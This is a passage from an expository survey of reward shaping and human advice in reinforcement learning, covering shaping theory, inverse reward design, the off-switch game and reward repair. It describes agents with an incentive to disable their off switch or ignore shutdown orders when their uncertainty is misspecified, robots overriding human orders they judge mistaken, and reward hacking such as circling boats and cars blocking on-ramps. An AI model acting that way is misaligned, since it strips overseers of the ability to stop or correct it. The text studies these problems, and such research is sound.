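Advisors often recommend actions, and a potential over states has no place for these. Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan (2003), in *Principled Methods for Advising Reinforcement Learning Agents*, therefore gave potentials to pairs of states and actions:

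F = γΦ(s', a') − Φ(s, a)

The terms cancel as before, but each action's value now drops by its own potential, which can change which action ranks highest. Suppose an advisor correctly recommends walking, and the designer gives walking a potential of 10 and standing a potential of 0. With γ = 0.99, walking at 1 m/s throughout is worth 625, and standing for one step first is worth 623.75. After shaping, the values are 615 and 623.75, so an agent that picks the action with the higher value stands still despite the advice.

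To fix this, the agent adds Φ(s, a) back whenever it chooses an action. At the start of training, when all learned values are zero, its choices depend only on the potential, so the robot walks. Once the learned values are accurate, adding Φ(s, a) exactly cancels the subtraction, and the agent's choices depend only on the environment reward.

Writing such potentials by hand is awkward. Suppose an advisor recommends the same action in two states, and the designer gives it a potential of 1 in both. If the action leads from one state to the other, the undiscounted shaping reward is 1 − 1 = 0, so the agent gets no bonus for following the advice. Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues wanted advisors to be able to specify any bonus and have a program convert it into a potential (*Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, 2015).

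Their program learns the potential Φ during training. It estimates action values using the negative of the advisor's bonus as the reward, and uses these estimates as Φ. For a bonus of 2 per step of standing, the value of standing for ever is −2 ÷ 0.01 = −200. The shaping reward for another step of standing is then 0.99 × (−200) + 200 = 2, which is the bonus the advisor asked for. Harutyunyan and colleagues argued that because the potential starts at zero, the agent has nothing to add back and can choose the action with the highest learned value.

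The experiment used a 20 × 20 grid with the goal in one corner and a bonus for moving right or down, towards it. An agent that received the bonus directly did worse as training went on, because it found a cycle that gave more reward than reaching the goal. An agent using the learned potential found the goal sooner than one without advice.

### The error and its correction

There is reason to doubt the claim even without checking the algebra. If the program gives the full bonus of 2 for every step of standing, the robot gets the same rewards as under the plain bonus, and any plain bonus above 1.25 makes standing optimal at walking pace.

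Behboudian and colleagues, including Harutyunyan, found the error in the original derivation. The derivation sums the shaping rewards from the first step of training, when the potential is zero. But the agent has to choose actions at every later step t, and summing from there leaves the term −Φₜ(s, a), where Φₜ is the potential at step t. By then the learned potential is far from zero and differs between actions.

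Suppose a simplified robot can switch freely between standing and walking at 1 m/s. It has been standing, and the learned potential has converged for that behaviour. The table compares two choices for the next step, after which the robot always stands.

| Next step | Value under the environment reward | Learned potential | Value after shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 500 | −200 | 700 |
| Walk | 501.25 | −198 | 699.25 |

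If the robot chooses by the last column, it keeps standing. Adding the current potential back gives 500 and 501.25, so the robot starts to walk. Potentials that depend only on the state don't have this problem, even if they change during training, because they lower the values of all actions in a state by the same amount.

The original experiments used only helpful advice, so they could not reveal the error. Behboudian and colleagues built a 2 × 2 grid with an advisor who rewarded the agent for moving away from the goal. Over 50 runs, the original method failed to settle on the shortest route, even when the agent explored more. The corrected version, which adds back the current potential, found that route.

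However, when the advisor on the same grid encouraged moves towards the goal, the corrected agent learned more slowly than one with no advice. With a positive bonus, the learned potential keeps falling during training. The agent adds the latest, most negative potential back to its values, which still reflect the milder ones from earlier steps. For a while, it is therefore biased against the actions the advisor recommends.

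### Fading the advice out

Behboudian and colleagues' own solution, policy invariant explicit shaping, leaves the reward alone. The agent learns one set of action values, Q, from the environment reward and a second set, A, from the advisor's bonus. It chooses the action with the highest

Q(s, a) + ξ × A(s, a)

Here ξ is a trust weight that sets how strongly the advice affects the agent's choices. It starts at 1 and drops by 1/C after each episode until it reaches zero. (The paper stores A with its sign reversed and subtracts it.)

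For the simplified robot with a bonus of 2, the advice favours standing by 2 points and the environment reward favours walking by 1.25. If the agent has learned both sets of values accurately, it switches to walking when ξ falls below 0.625, which happens after 19 episodes with C = 50. After the fiftieth episode the advice has no effect, and the usual conditions for learning an optimal policy apply, including enough exploration.

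On the small grid, this method found the best route despite bad advice, and it learned slightly faster with good advice. Good advice helped more on the 20 × 20 grid and in cart-pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. But the researchers tuned C to the advice. On the small grid, a C of 5 worked best for the bad advisor and 50 for the good one. A designer who knows that an advisor is bad could simply ignore it.

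*Bandit-Based Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping for Incorporating External Advice in Reinforcement Learning* (Satsangi and Behboudian, 2023) addresses this problem by comparing returns during training. In each episode, the agent follows either the policy it has learned from the advice or the one it has learned from the environment reward. The comparison is hard because the environment-reward policy starts out poor and improves with practice. A humanoid that falls after 200 steps of walking gets a return of 1,250, while one that stands still gets 5,000. A selection rule that assumes fixed returns would keep choosing to stand, and the robot would get little practice at walking.

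Their simplest rule picks each policy half the time until the advised policy has the lower average return, then drops it permanently. It never drops the agent's own policy, so bad advice can't permanently keep the agent from the optimal policy. Dropping bad advice can take many episodes, though. If the robot's own policy returns 1,250 in each of its first 100 episodes and 6,250 in every one after that, its average passes the advised policy's 5,000 only after 300 more episodes. By then the robot has also spent about 400 episodes standing, as advised. The rule may also drop a good advisor after an unlucky run. Two more complex rules forecast each policy's future returns, assuming that returns never fall with practice. Other methods learn the trust weight or let it vary from state to state.

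### Advice that only guides exploration

A more cautious approach uses advice only to decide what the agent tries next. In *Using Advice in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues let an advisor write recommendations in linear temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "eventually". In their example, an agent on a grid must fetch a key and take it to a locked door. The agent loses 1 point for each action and 10 for stepping on nails, and gains 1,000 for reaching the door with the key. Typical advice is "eventually be at the key, and after that eventually be at the door" or "always avoid the nails".

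A program turns each formula into a small diagram of stages, which tracks how far the agent has got with the advice. The agent also needs a rough estimate of how many moves will take it to an object, and this estimate can ignore walls. The learning algorithm is a variant of R-MAX, which works as follows without advice:

1. The agent records which actions it has tried in which states, and what happened.
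2. It assumes that every untried action pays the maximum reward, so it heads for the nearest one.
3. When it has tried everything it can reach, it computes the best policy from its records.

Advice changes only the second step. The agent heads for the untried action that seems closest to making progress on the advice, and avoids those that seem likely to violate it. If every untried action within reach seems likely to violate the advice, the agent tries them anyway.

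The proof of convergence covers deterministic dynamics, where trying an action once shows exactly what it does. The agent keeps looking for untried actions whatever the advisor recommends, so it eventually knows everything it can reach and can compute the optimal policy. The 2017 paper also claims a near-optimal result for random dynamics. A year later, in *Advice-Based Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, the same researchers say only that they expect this result to hold, and they call for further investigation.

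Even when the advice was deliberately misleading and told the agent to go to every nail, the agent still converged to an optimal policy. More surprisingly, an agent given the sensible advice to get the key and then go to the door took longer to find the best policy than an agent without advice. It quickly found a route that followed the advice, but the route crossed nails, and the agent had spent its early steps heading for the key and the door instead of exploring nearby.

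On larger maps, the agent needed advice to succeed. The researchers generated ten maps, each with four rooms in a row and holes that deducted 1,000 points and ended the episode. Without advice, the agent never reached the last door in 50,000 steps. It also failed with advice about keys and doors alone, because it kept falling into holes. It performed best with both that advice and a warning to avoid holes and nails.

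The convergence guarantee requires the agent to try everything within reach, so the warning "avoid the holes" only makes it try the holes last. That is acceptable in a simulator, but not for a physical robot near a staircase. The method also needs a manageable list of states, and the humanoid's states can't be listed this way because each consists of 376 continuous numbers.

### What the guarantees leave open

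All these results concern the policy that is optimal at the end. Bahrpeyma stresses that preserving the optimum does not determine how quickly the agent learns or how it behaves while learning. There are partial results on speed. One line of work shows that when shaping keeps the number of decisions between an action and an informative reward small, learning time depends on the size of a critical region instead of the whole task. But a designer has to choose a potential that achieves this, and an advisor with a false mental model may supply one that leads the agent the wrong way.

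Whether a potential has any effect also depends on the learning algorithm. The search method that Mania and colleagues used on the humanoid compares the returns of whole episodes. With γ set to 1 and zero potential at the end of every episode, potential-based advice shifts every return by the same constant, so it can't cause the search to settle on standing still or help it escape that behavior. The potential does affect algorithms that learn from individual steps, and it can help or hinder them.

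With neural networks, shifting the potentials can affect learning even when it doesn't change the ranking of policies. For example, adding 100 to every potential except the terminal ones preserves the ranking but, at γ = 0.99, lowers the shaping reward of each nonterminal step by 1 point. Bahrpeyma cites experiments in which such a shift measurably changed how well shaping worked.

Many of these algorithms also store past experience and learn from it later. If the potential has changed since the experience was stored, and the program uses the new potential for the state the agent entered but the old one for the state it left, the terms no longer cancel and the guarantee no longer holds.

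The larger problem is that these guarantees assume the environment reward is the true goal. In the boat race, going round in circles scores more than finishing. An advisor who wants the boat to finish could supply a potential that rises along the course, and the boat might reach the finish line earlier in training. But once the agent discovers that circling scores more, it will circle, because the theorem guarantees that the advice cannot change which policy is best. Fading the advice out or using it only for exploration leads to the same result. In each case, the protection against a mistaken advisor also prevents a well-informed advisor from correcting the reward.

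The same goes for the advisor who understands the humanoid's reward but wants the robot to stay still because people are working beside it. Of these methods, only the plain bonus can make standing optimal, and it has to exceed 6.25 per step for a robot that can run at 5 m/s.

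## Theory: when to believe the person over the reward

Advice can correct a faulty reward only if the agent treats the reward as fallible. The reward and the advice are then both evidence about what people want. Which one to follow depends on how likely each is to be wrong and how bad the mistake would be.

Suppose the humanoid could walk at 1 m/s for a whole episode, but its advisor tells it to stand. If the advisor has no good reason, standing forgoes the 1,250 points that the walk would have earned. If the advisor does have a good reason, such as people working nearby, walking does harm worth 10,000 points. The second figure is invented, and both now measure what people want instead of what the environment pays. Let p be the chance that the advisor is right. On average:

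- standing costs (1 − p) × 1,250
- walking costs p × 10,000

Standing is the better choice when p is above 1,250 ÷ 11,250, or about 11 per cent. The agent should therefore stand even if such an advisor is wrong five times out of six.

In general, the threshold is the cost of following the advice needlessly, divided by the sum of the two costs. It moves a long way with the stakes:

| Forgone by standing needlessly | Harm from walking wrongly | Stand if p is above |
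|---|---|---|
| 1,250 | 1,250 | 50% |
| 1,250 | 10,000 | 11% |
| 1,250 | 100,000 | 1.2% |
| 6,250 (a robot that runs at 5 m/s) | 10,000 | 38% |

The agent can estimate p with Bayes' rule. Suppose walking is harmful in 5 per cent of situations, and the advisor says "stand" in 90 per cent of those and in 20 per cent of the rest. Before any advice, p is 5 per cent and the agent should walk. If the advisor says "stand", p rises to 0.045 ÷ (0.045 + 0.19), or about 19 per cent, and the agent should stand, even though the advisor is probably wrong. If the advisor says "stand" equally often in both kinds of situation, p stays at 5 per cent and the agent should ignore the advice.

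### When a question is worth its price

The agent could also stop and ask whether there is a reason to stand. If the answer is always correct, it removes the expected cost of a mistake, so it is worth the smaller of the two costs above. That is 100 points at p = 1 per cent and 625 at p = 50 per cent. An answer is worth most at the threshold, about 1,111 points, because the two costs are equal there.

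If asking loses the agent 200 points through delay and annoyance, the agent should ask whenever p is between 2 and 84 per cent. It should walk without asking if p is below that range and stand without asking if p is above it. Asking is less valuable when answers are unreliable. If one answer in ten is wrong, the value of asking at the threshold falls from 1,111 points to 889.

The hard part is arriving at the figure of 10,000 for the harm. The humanoid's reward formula has no term for people, so an agent that takes the formula literally estimates the harm as zero and never has a reason to stop.

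### What a written reward is evidence of

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed a way for an agent to work out where its reward is unreliable. The method treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants, chosen with particular situations in mind. A designer who tests a robot on grass and dirt chooses a reward that produces good behaviour on those surfaces, but that reward doesn't show what the designer thinks of lava.

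The model assumes that designers tend to write rewards that work well in the training environment:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × V)

V is the value, under the true reward, of the behaviour that the written reward produces in training. β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible true reward, given the written one.

Suppose there are two candidates for what the humanoid's designer wants. Under one, only speed and balance matter. The other also deducts 10,000 points for walking close to a person. If the designer trained the robot in an empty simulator, every policy has the same value there under both candidates. The written reward is therefore equally likely under both, and seeing it doesn't change the agent's odds between them. In the empty simulator, walking is better under both candidates, so advice to stand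 is probably mistaken. In a room with people, the better action depends on which candidate is correct. The written reward can't determine that, and the advisor's word may be enough to push p past the threshold.

Computing these probabilities exactly is impractical because scaling the formula requires summing over every reward the designer might have written and solving a planning problem for each. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used two approximations. One samples a limited number of alternative rewards. The other treats the behaviour that the written reward produces in training as expert demonstrations, with a larger β counting as more demonstrations.

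They tested both on grid maps called Lavaland. The training map was 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and on the test maps 5 per cent of the cells were lava. The agent sampled possible true rewards and planned for the worst of them at each step. It entered lava less often than an agent that took the written reward literally. It also did better when a lava cell looked like the target to one of its two sensors, because it went to a target that both sensors agreed on. In a harder version, the agent had no lava detector and only 50 raw measurements per cell. The method still helped, but much less when the designer had defined the reward on the output of a terrain classifier, which could mistake lava for the target.

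Planning for the worst case ignores the threshold, so an agent that plans this way near people would stand still even if the chance of harm were 0.1 per cent, because one pessimistic candidate in its sample would rule out walking. The authors acknowledge that their agent would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as readily as lava, and they expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will make better use of the probabilities.

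The method also takes several things as given, which *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) lists as the written reward, the alternatives the designer could have chosen, and the behaviour each would produce. The agent must also know which environment the designer had in mind, much as expectation alignment requires a model of the person's beliefs. In the boat race, the score is weak evidence about circling if the designer pictured a course on which points and winning go together, but if the agent assumes the designer knew about the loop, the same score suggests that circling is acceptable.

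Designers can narrow the gaps by considering more situations. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), the designer writes a separate reward for each of several environments, and the method combines them as independent evidence about one true reward. For the humanoid, the designer might write one reward for an empty hall and another for a room with people.

### Obeying orders or inferring what they are for

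An agent can pool many orders to estimate what the advisor wants, then override an order that looks like a mistake. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) worked out when this works better than always obeying. At each step of their model, a person orders an action and the robot chooses whether to carry it out. The person's preferences are a weighted sum of the action's features, such as its speed or its distance from people. The robot observes the features and has to infer the weights from the orders. The person makes mistakes at random, and serious mistakes are rarer than minor ones.

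The *autonomy advantage* is the extra reward the robot earns, on average, compared with always obeying. It can be positive only if the robot sometimes disobeys. Milli and colleagues prove that the best robot averages over the weights that the orders so far suggest, then takes the action that scores highest under that average. On average, this robot never does worse than an obedient one, and the two behave identically only when the person never errs.

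Suppose an advisor chooses between the same two routes each day and names the better one 80 per cent of the time. After five days, there is a 94 per cent chance that the route they have named more often is the better one. For an advisor who is right only 60 per cent of the time, the chance is 68 per cent. The robot can eventually gain more by overruling the worse advisor, because 40 per cent of that person's orders are wrong, but it takes longer to find out which ones. Simulations by Milli and colleagues, with ten actions and ten features at each step, showed the same pattern.

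Pooling orders helps with a careless advisor because random errors cancel out. It doesn't help if the advisor's mental model is false. If the courier's advisor wrongly thinks that the bridge may collapse, the advisor will recommend the road every day, and more orders will only strengthen the robot's estimate that the road is better. Such mismatches are common. According to *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), it is well known that the standard models of human behaviour are wrong in most applications.

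Milli and colleagues examined two ways the robot's model of the person could be wrong. The first is a wrong estimate of how often the person errs. This changes what the theoretically best robot does, because that robot balances the orders against its starting assumptions. A simpler robot, which has no starting assumptions and picks the weights that make the orders most likely, takes the same actions whatever error rate it assumes. It is also at least as likely to follow the person's first order as any other robot that infers weights.

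If the robot's model leaves out a feature the person cares about, the autonomy advantage can become negative, meaning the robot would do better to obey blindly. For example, a humanoid whose model contains only speed and balance can't represent an objection to walking near people, so it treats "stop" as a mistake and keeps walking. Irrelevant extra features do far less harm. They make the robot more obedient for a time, but it still reaches the maximum advantage in the end. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should include too many features rather than too few.

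They also devised a check for missing features. The robot obeys its first ten orders unconditionally. For each one, it computes whether it would have obeyed using weights estimated from that order alone. If it would have disobeyed noticeably often, no weights in the model can explain some of the orders, and the robot keeps obeying. In simulation, a robot with this check did better than one without it when features were missing, and equally well when none were. But an order fails the check only if some other action is better under every possible set of weights, so the check can fail to detect that an important feature is missing if wrong weights happen to explain each order.

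The robot has options besides obeying and overriding. In a scenario from *When Robots Say No* (2025), a benchmark for robots that receive unsafe orders, a supervisor tells a robot to lift a crate heavier than it is rated to lift. The robot can refuse and offer to fetch a dolly, which serves the supervisor's purpose without following the order.

### The value of leaving the off switch alone

An order to stop is the most important kind to get right, and an agent that maximises a fixed reward has a reason to prevent it, because the agent earns no more reward once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a robot that is uncertain how much its planned action is worth to the person. The robot can act at once and bypass the person, switch itself off for a value of zero, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the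 robot off.

With the humanoid's numbers, suppose the action is walking, "off" means standing still, and the chance of harm is 5 per cent. We first assume that the person always decides correctly.

| Robot's choice | Average value to the person |
|---|---|
| Walk at once | 0.95 × 1,250 − 0.05 × 10,000 = 687.5 |
| Switch off | 0 |
| Propose and wait | 0.95 × 1,250 + 0.05 × 0 = 1,187.5 |

Waiting is worth 500 points more than walking at once. A correct answer in the earlier example would be worth the same amount, because the person's decision reveals whether the walk is harmful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person is perfectly rational, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

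The robot has a reason to leave its off switch working only if the person's choice to use it depends on the value of the robot's action. A switch that went off at random, as in a power cut, would carry no information about that value. "The Off-Switch Game" gives the example of an autonomous car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to offer the passenger a big red off switch.

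If the humanoid's supervisor makes the wrong decision with the same probability in both cases, waiting is the better choice only while that probability is below about 30 per cent. People are usually more careful when more is at stake, though, and the paper models this with

P(person allows the action) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−U/β))

where U is the action's value and a larger β means a more erratic person. With β = 1,250, the supervisor needlessly stops 27 per cent of harmless walks but lets through only about one harmful walk in 3,000. Waiting is then worth about 868 points, still more than the 687.5 for walking at once.

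When the robot's belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the advantage of waiting is

σ² × (how steeply the person's approval rises with U) − |μ| × (chance that the person overrules the robot)

The case for waiting is therefore stronger when the agent is more uncertain and weaker when the person is more erratic. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any pattern of beliefs and human errors, on the grounds that the bell curve and the formula for errors are usually unrealistic.

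Designers can't simply make the robot as uncertain as possible. A robot that knows nothing about what people want can't choose a sensible action to propose, and the loss grows with the number of actions available. The game also gives the robot only one source of information about what people want. If it had another, it might disable the switch, learn from that source, and then decide for itself.

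The off-switch game is based on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a general framework in which a robot tries to maximise a reward that only the person knows. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects that the robot's incentive to accept shutdown depends on whether the programmers correctly set up its uncertainty about the reward. Carey constructs cases in which an error in the range of rewards the robot considers removes its incentive to follow shutdown commands.

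A small error can be enough, as the humanoid example shows. Suppose a programmer enters the chance of harm as 0.1 per cent instead of 5. The robot calculates that waiting is worthwhile only if the supervisor decides wrongly less than 0.8 per cent of the time, so it walks without waiting for almost any real supervisor. If the programmer leaves out the possibility of harm, the robot gives it zero probability, and Bayes' rule cannot raise that however often the supervisor reaches for the switch. This is the missing-feature problem again, in a setting where it matters more. Milli and colleagues proposed favouring obedience while the models are poor. Carey argues for systems that obey shutdown commands under weaker assumptions, for example that one small, verified module works correctly, and discusses why simple versions are hard to achieve.

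### Repairing the reward

An agent that defers to a person still has the faulty reward, and will need the person again the next time. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, use people's preferences to correct the reward itself. Their method adds a learned correction to the written reward at every step:

repaired reward = written reward + correction

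It also needs a reference policy, such as a rough set of rules or an imitation of a few human demonstrations. The method repeats four steps.

1. It trains a policy on the current reward, starting with the written one.
2. It runs this policy and the reference policy several times each.
3. An advisor compares each run of one with each run of the other and says which is better.
4. A neural network learns a correction from all the comparisons so far.

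Many corrections would fit the same comparisons. Suppose a boat earns 2,000 points by circling and 1,000 by finishing the race, and the advisor prefers the finish. The network could lower the reward for circling or raise the reward for the route the reference boat took, but raising it would teach the agent to copy a mediocre policy. The training objective favours lowering the reward for circling, and also discourages correcting runs that the written reward already ranks correctly. The objective therefore suits written rewards that are too high for bad behaviour. According to Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang and colleagues, 2026) identifies these errors as the harmful ones.

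They tested the method on four simulated tasks in which agents were known to exploit the written reward.

| Task | What the written reward gets wrong | What the agent learns to do | Comparisons per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic rules | Omits the political cost of lockdowns | Keep strict rules when infections are low | 6,241 |
| Insulin dosing | Puts the cost of treatment first | Save money at the expense of the patient's health | 1,521 |
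| Motorway traffic | Pays for average speed, not short journeys | Block the on-ramp with autonomous cars | 361 |
| Watering tomatoes | Pays when the tomatoes merely look watered | Stay at a sprinkler that makes them look watered | 361 |

After two rounds, the repaired rewards produced much better policies than every rival method on three of the tasks. On the traffic task, the method matched a rival that learns a whole reward from preferences. Across nine independent runs of each method, its advantage over every rival was statistically significant in at least one round on every task except traffic. No rival was significantly better on any task after the comparisons began. The final policies also outperformed the reference policies, and starting from a random reference policy made little difference.

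Learning a reward from scratch can fail, as the tomato task shows. After 1,800 comparisons, that method had learned to reward the agent for entering any cell with a tomato, so the agent stayed at one plant. *Residual Reward Models for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Cao and colleagues, 2025) also adds a learned correction to a written reward, and reports good results on robot manipulation. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues applied this residual method to the tomato task, it compared only runs of its own policy, all of which headed for the sprinkler. The comparisons therefore gave it information about the plants along the way but little about the rest of the garden. Including runs of a reference policy in the comparisons provides the missing contrast.

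These tests used a program instead of people, because experts would have cost too much. The program generated preferences from the true reward, with some random errors. Two rounds of the pandemic task take 12,482 comparisons, although each round draws on only 158 separate runs. Performance on the tomato task fell when the simulated advisor made more errors, for example judging a pair correctly 75 per cent of the time instead of 90. The method failed on the same task when it started from a random reward, which suggests that the written reward must contain some useful information. On the insulin task, training for much longer on the repaired reward eventually made the policy worse.

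The theory guarantees only that, with error-free preferences and every possible pair of runs compared, a policy that has stopped changing is at least as good as the reference policy. It may not be the best possible policy. Once the agent outperforms the reference and the reward ranks the two correctly, further comparisons provide little basis for changing anything.

The method also assumes that the advisor's preferences reflect the true goal. If people are working near the humanoid, an advisor who prefers runs in which it stands can supply the penalty that the reward formula lacks. But an advisor who mistakenly thinks the task is to stand will prefer the same runs, and the method will lower the reward for walking until standing scores higher.

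## Simulations with advice that is wrong by design

When the environment reward is the true goal, researchers can write bad advice on purpose and measure how much it hurts performance. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020) did this in *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards* to test BiPaRS, a method that learns during training how much to use the advice. Verma and colleagues later based their humanoid experiment on this work.

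The problem that BiPaRS addresses is familiar to anyone who has designed an agent for the shooting game Doom. The designer has to put numbers on picking up objects, losing health and running out of ammunition, with nothing to show which numbers are right, and may not know the game well. Potential-based shaping keeps such numbers from changing the optimal policy, but it still applies them all at full strength. BiPaRS multiplies them by a trust weight:

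training reward = r + z × f

Here r is the environment reward, f is the shaping reward made from the advice, and z is the trust weight. A neural network computes a separate z for each state and action, and every z starts near 1. BiPaRS then pursues two objectives at different levels:

- **Lower level:** find the policy with the highest return on r + z × f.
- **Upper level:** find the weights z for which that policy has the highest return on r alone.

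Judging a set of weights properly would take a complete training run, because the policy has to adapt to them first. BiPaRS therefore alternates between improving the policy and improving the weights. It uses a meta-gradient, an estimate of how slightly different weights would have changed the result of one round of training.

1. The agent acts in the environment and collects r + z × f.
2. It updates its policy, making actions more likely if high totals followed them.
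3. BiPaRS calculates how a small change in each weight would have altered that update. This is possible because the weights enter the totals by simple multiplication.
4. The agent acts again with the updated policy, and this time only r counts.
5. BiPaRS moves each weight in the direction that would have improved the result of step 4.

Take the simplified robot again, which earns 5 points per step for standing and 6.25 for walking, with advice that adds a bonus of 2 for standing. Suppose that it starts out doing each half the time. With a learning rate of 1, a single update has these results:

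| Weight z | Training reward for standing | Chance of standing after the update | Average environment reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 54.7% | 5.57 |
| 0.625 | 6.25 | 50.0% | 5.63 |
| 0 | 5 | 42.2% | 5.72 |
| −1 | 3 | 30.7% | 5.87 |

When the advice has full weight, the robot learns to stand more. Every reduction in the weight improves the last column, including reductions below zero, where the advice becomes a penalty for standing. A robot with this penalty learns to favor walking sooner than one that ignores the advice and has to discover from the environment reward that walking is better.

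Hu and colleagues tested three versions. The plain meta-gradient follows the steps above. The incremental version also tracks how earlier updates depended on earlier weights, which takes much more computation. Explicit mapping, which takes the least computation, feeds the weights into the policy as an extra input and measures how the agent's choices change with them.

### Advice that is exactly backwards

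Most of the deliberately bad advice was given in cart-pole, a pole-balancing task. An episode lasts at most 200 steps, and the environment reward is −1 if it ends in failure and 0 otherwise. In one variant the agent pushes left or right with a fixed force, and in the other it also chooses how hard to push. All results are averages over 20 runs.

Every method did well with helpful advice, which gave a bonus of 0.1 for pushing in the direction of the lean. In the fixed-force variant, the agent lasted about 170 steps without advice and nearly 200 with it. BiPaRS treated the advice as useful, keeping the weights on it positive. In the variable-force variant, the average weight rose from 1 to 1.5 with the plain meta-gradient and to 1.8 with the incremental one.

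The harmful advice was a penalty of 0.1 whenever the pole's lean got smaller. Agents that added this penalty directly to their reward did poorly throughout training. So did agents using the learned potential of Harutyunyan and colleagues, as expected from the error that Behboudian and colleagues found in its derivation. In the variable-force variant, both meta-gradient versions of BiPaRS reached about 180 steps, close to the result without any advice, and explicit mapping reached about 130. In the fixed-force variant, the meta-gradient versions kept the pole up longer than the agent without advice.

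The weights had turned negative, so the agents were using the advice in reverse. Hu and colleagues then kept the learned weights and used them to train new policies from scratch. These policies learned faster than before and ended up better than policies trained without advice. An advisor who is always wrong about a two-way choice provides as much information as one who is always right, and the agent can learn from the environment reward which kind it has.

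Few mistaken advisors are wrong in a way that can be corrected by reversing their advice. Reversing "push right" gives "push left", but the opposite of "stand still" includes both walking and falling over. A negative weight on standing would encourage both, and the humanoid would still have to learn which one to choose from the environment reward.

Hu and colleagues also set the learning rate for the weights 50 times higher in the tests with harmful and random advice than in the test with helpful advice, so that the weights would move away from 1 quickly. A designer who does not know how good the advice is has no such basis for choosing the learning rate, or for choosing the speed of fading in Behboudian and colleagues' method.

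When advice is entirely good or entirely bad, a separate weight for every state is unnecessary. The method with a single weight for the whole task learned faster and better than every other method in both cases. Hu and colleagues therefore built a case that mixed good and bad advice in the variable-force variant. The agent gained 0.1 for reducing the lean when the pole leaned right, and lost 0.1 for doing so when it leaned left.

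A single weight can't suit both sides. A positive weight makes the advice harmful on the left, a negative weight makes it harmful on the right, and a weight of zero discards the good half of the advice. The single-weight method did worse than it had with uniform advice, and the versions with state-dependent weights did best.

Hu and colleagues suggest that designers can use the learned weights to judge the quality of their rewards. But even weights that help training may be a poor guide to where the advisor is mistaken. In Hu and colleagues' own map of 100 states, the weights changed considerably with the angle of the pole, as they should, but also with the position of the cart, which had no bearing on whether the advice was good.

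### Advice to use less force

Hu and colleagues also tested BiPaRS on five simulated robots in MuJoCo, including Humanoid-v2. The shaping reward favoured gentle movement:

f = w × (0.25 − average torque)

The average is taken over the torques' magnitudes, and w is chosen for each robot to bring f to the scale of the environment reward. For the humanoid, w is 20, so lowering the average torque by 0.0625 earns 1.25 points per step, as much as walking at 1 m/s. The humanoid's torques cannot exceed 0.4, so this is a strong incentive to use less torque.

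On Hopper, a one-legged robot, both meta-gradient versions earned far more reward than the rival methods. Their torque first fell and then rose again, as the weights adjusted to the lower reward from weak movements. Torque also rose on Walker2d, a two-legged robot. On two other robots, Swimmer and HalfCheetah, it still fell, but more slowly. The humanoid's large state made the full incremental calculation impractical, so the researchers shrank the policy network and left out one term.

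Hu and colleagues took the torque bonus from work on policies that must respect constraints, where the limit on torque was a safety requirement. They state that they care only about the environment reward here, and by that standard the method succeeded. But if the limit protects the motors, or people within reach of the robot, BiPaRS raises the torque despite the safety risk because following the limit would lower that reward.

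As with fading the advice out, a well-informed advisor cannot correct the reward, because the upper level measures everything by r. A negative weight is worse. If an advisor wants the humanoid to stand still because people are working beside it, the robot could get extra reward during training for moving.

### A rule about ladders

Advice can also do damage when it is nearly right. In *Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning*, Golivand, Shindo and colleagues (2025) trained agents on descriptions of objects and their relations, such as "on a ladder" or "left of a ladder", instead of raw images. In the Atari game Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo climbs ladders to reach her baby. After the researchers removed the enemies, the agent learned to play almost perfectly without advice.

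They then added a seemingly harmless rule that the agent should go up whenever it is on a ladder. They implemented it by raising the estimated value of climbing above that of the other actions. The agent began to climb down the ladder so that it could climb up again, and got stuck in a loop.

A short calculation shows how value can arise this way without any reward. Suppose the game gives no reward on the ladder, γ is 0.99, and the program always keeps the value of climbing at least 1 point above that of any other action. Waiting on the ladder is worth 0.99 times the value of being there. Climbing must be worth 1 more than that, so its value must be 100, since 0.99 × 100 + 1 = 100. At the top, stepping back onto the ladder is then worth 99, and the agent will do so unless going on to the baby is worth more.

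As a safeguard, the agent in Golivand and colleagues' method follows stored advice only with a certain probability, which can fall during training, so it never has to follow a bad rule. But the method also raises the values of advised actions, and an inflated value can mislead the agent even when it isn't following the advice.

The researchers scored each learned policy by counting how many rules it satisfied from a list written by the language model GPT-5, so the score measures agreement with GPT-5's description of good play. For play without enemies, the list had three rules. Agents satisfied all three when trained without advice, with the ladder rule alone, or with a shaping reward alone. The agent trained with both the rule and the shaping reward satisfied two.

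One lost rule out of three is weak evidence. The full score for the ladder rule alone is also hard to reconcile with an agent stuck on a ladder. Either the loop appeared only in combination with shaping, or the list of rules cannot detect it.

With a monkey added as an enemy, the agent satisfied only one of four rules in each of these setups. When it could ask an expert up to three questions during training, at the states where its policy was most uncertain, it satisfied three rules if the expert only named the best action, and all four if the expert also named the conditions that mattered. In the submarine game Seaquest, for example, "go up" applies whenever oxygen is low, however many divers are nearby. All this advice was meant to be correct, but if an expert named the wrong condition, the agent would repeat the mistake in every state that met that condition.

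### Advice with a stated uncertainty

Under the ladder rule, the advisor could not express doubt. In *Opinion-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, advice about a state consists of three numbers that add up to 1: belief that the state is good, disbelief, and uncertainty. This formalism, called subjective logic, distinguishes an advisor who thinks the chances are even from one who doesn't know.

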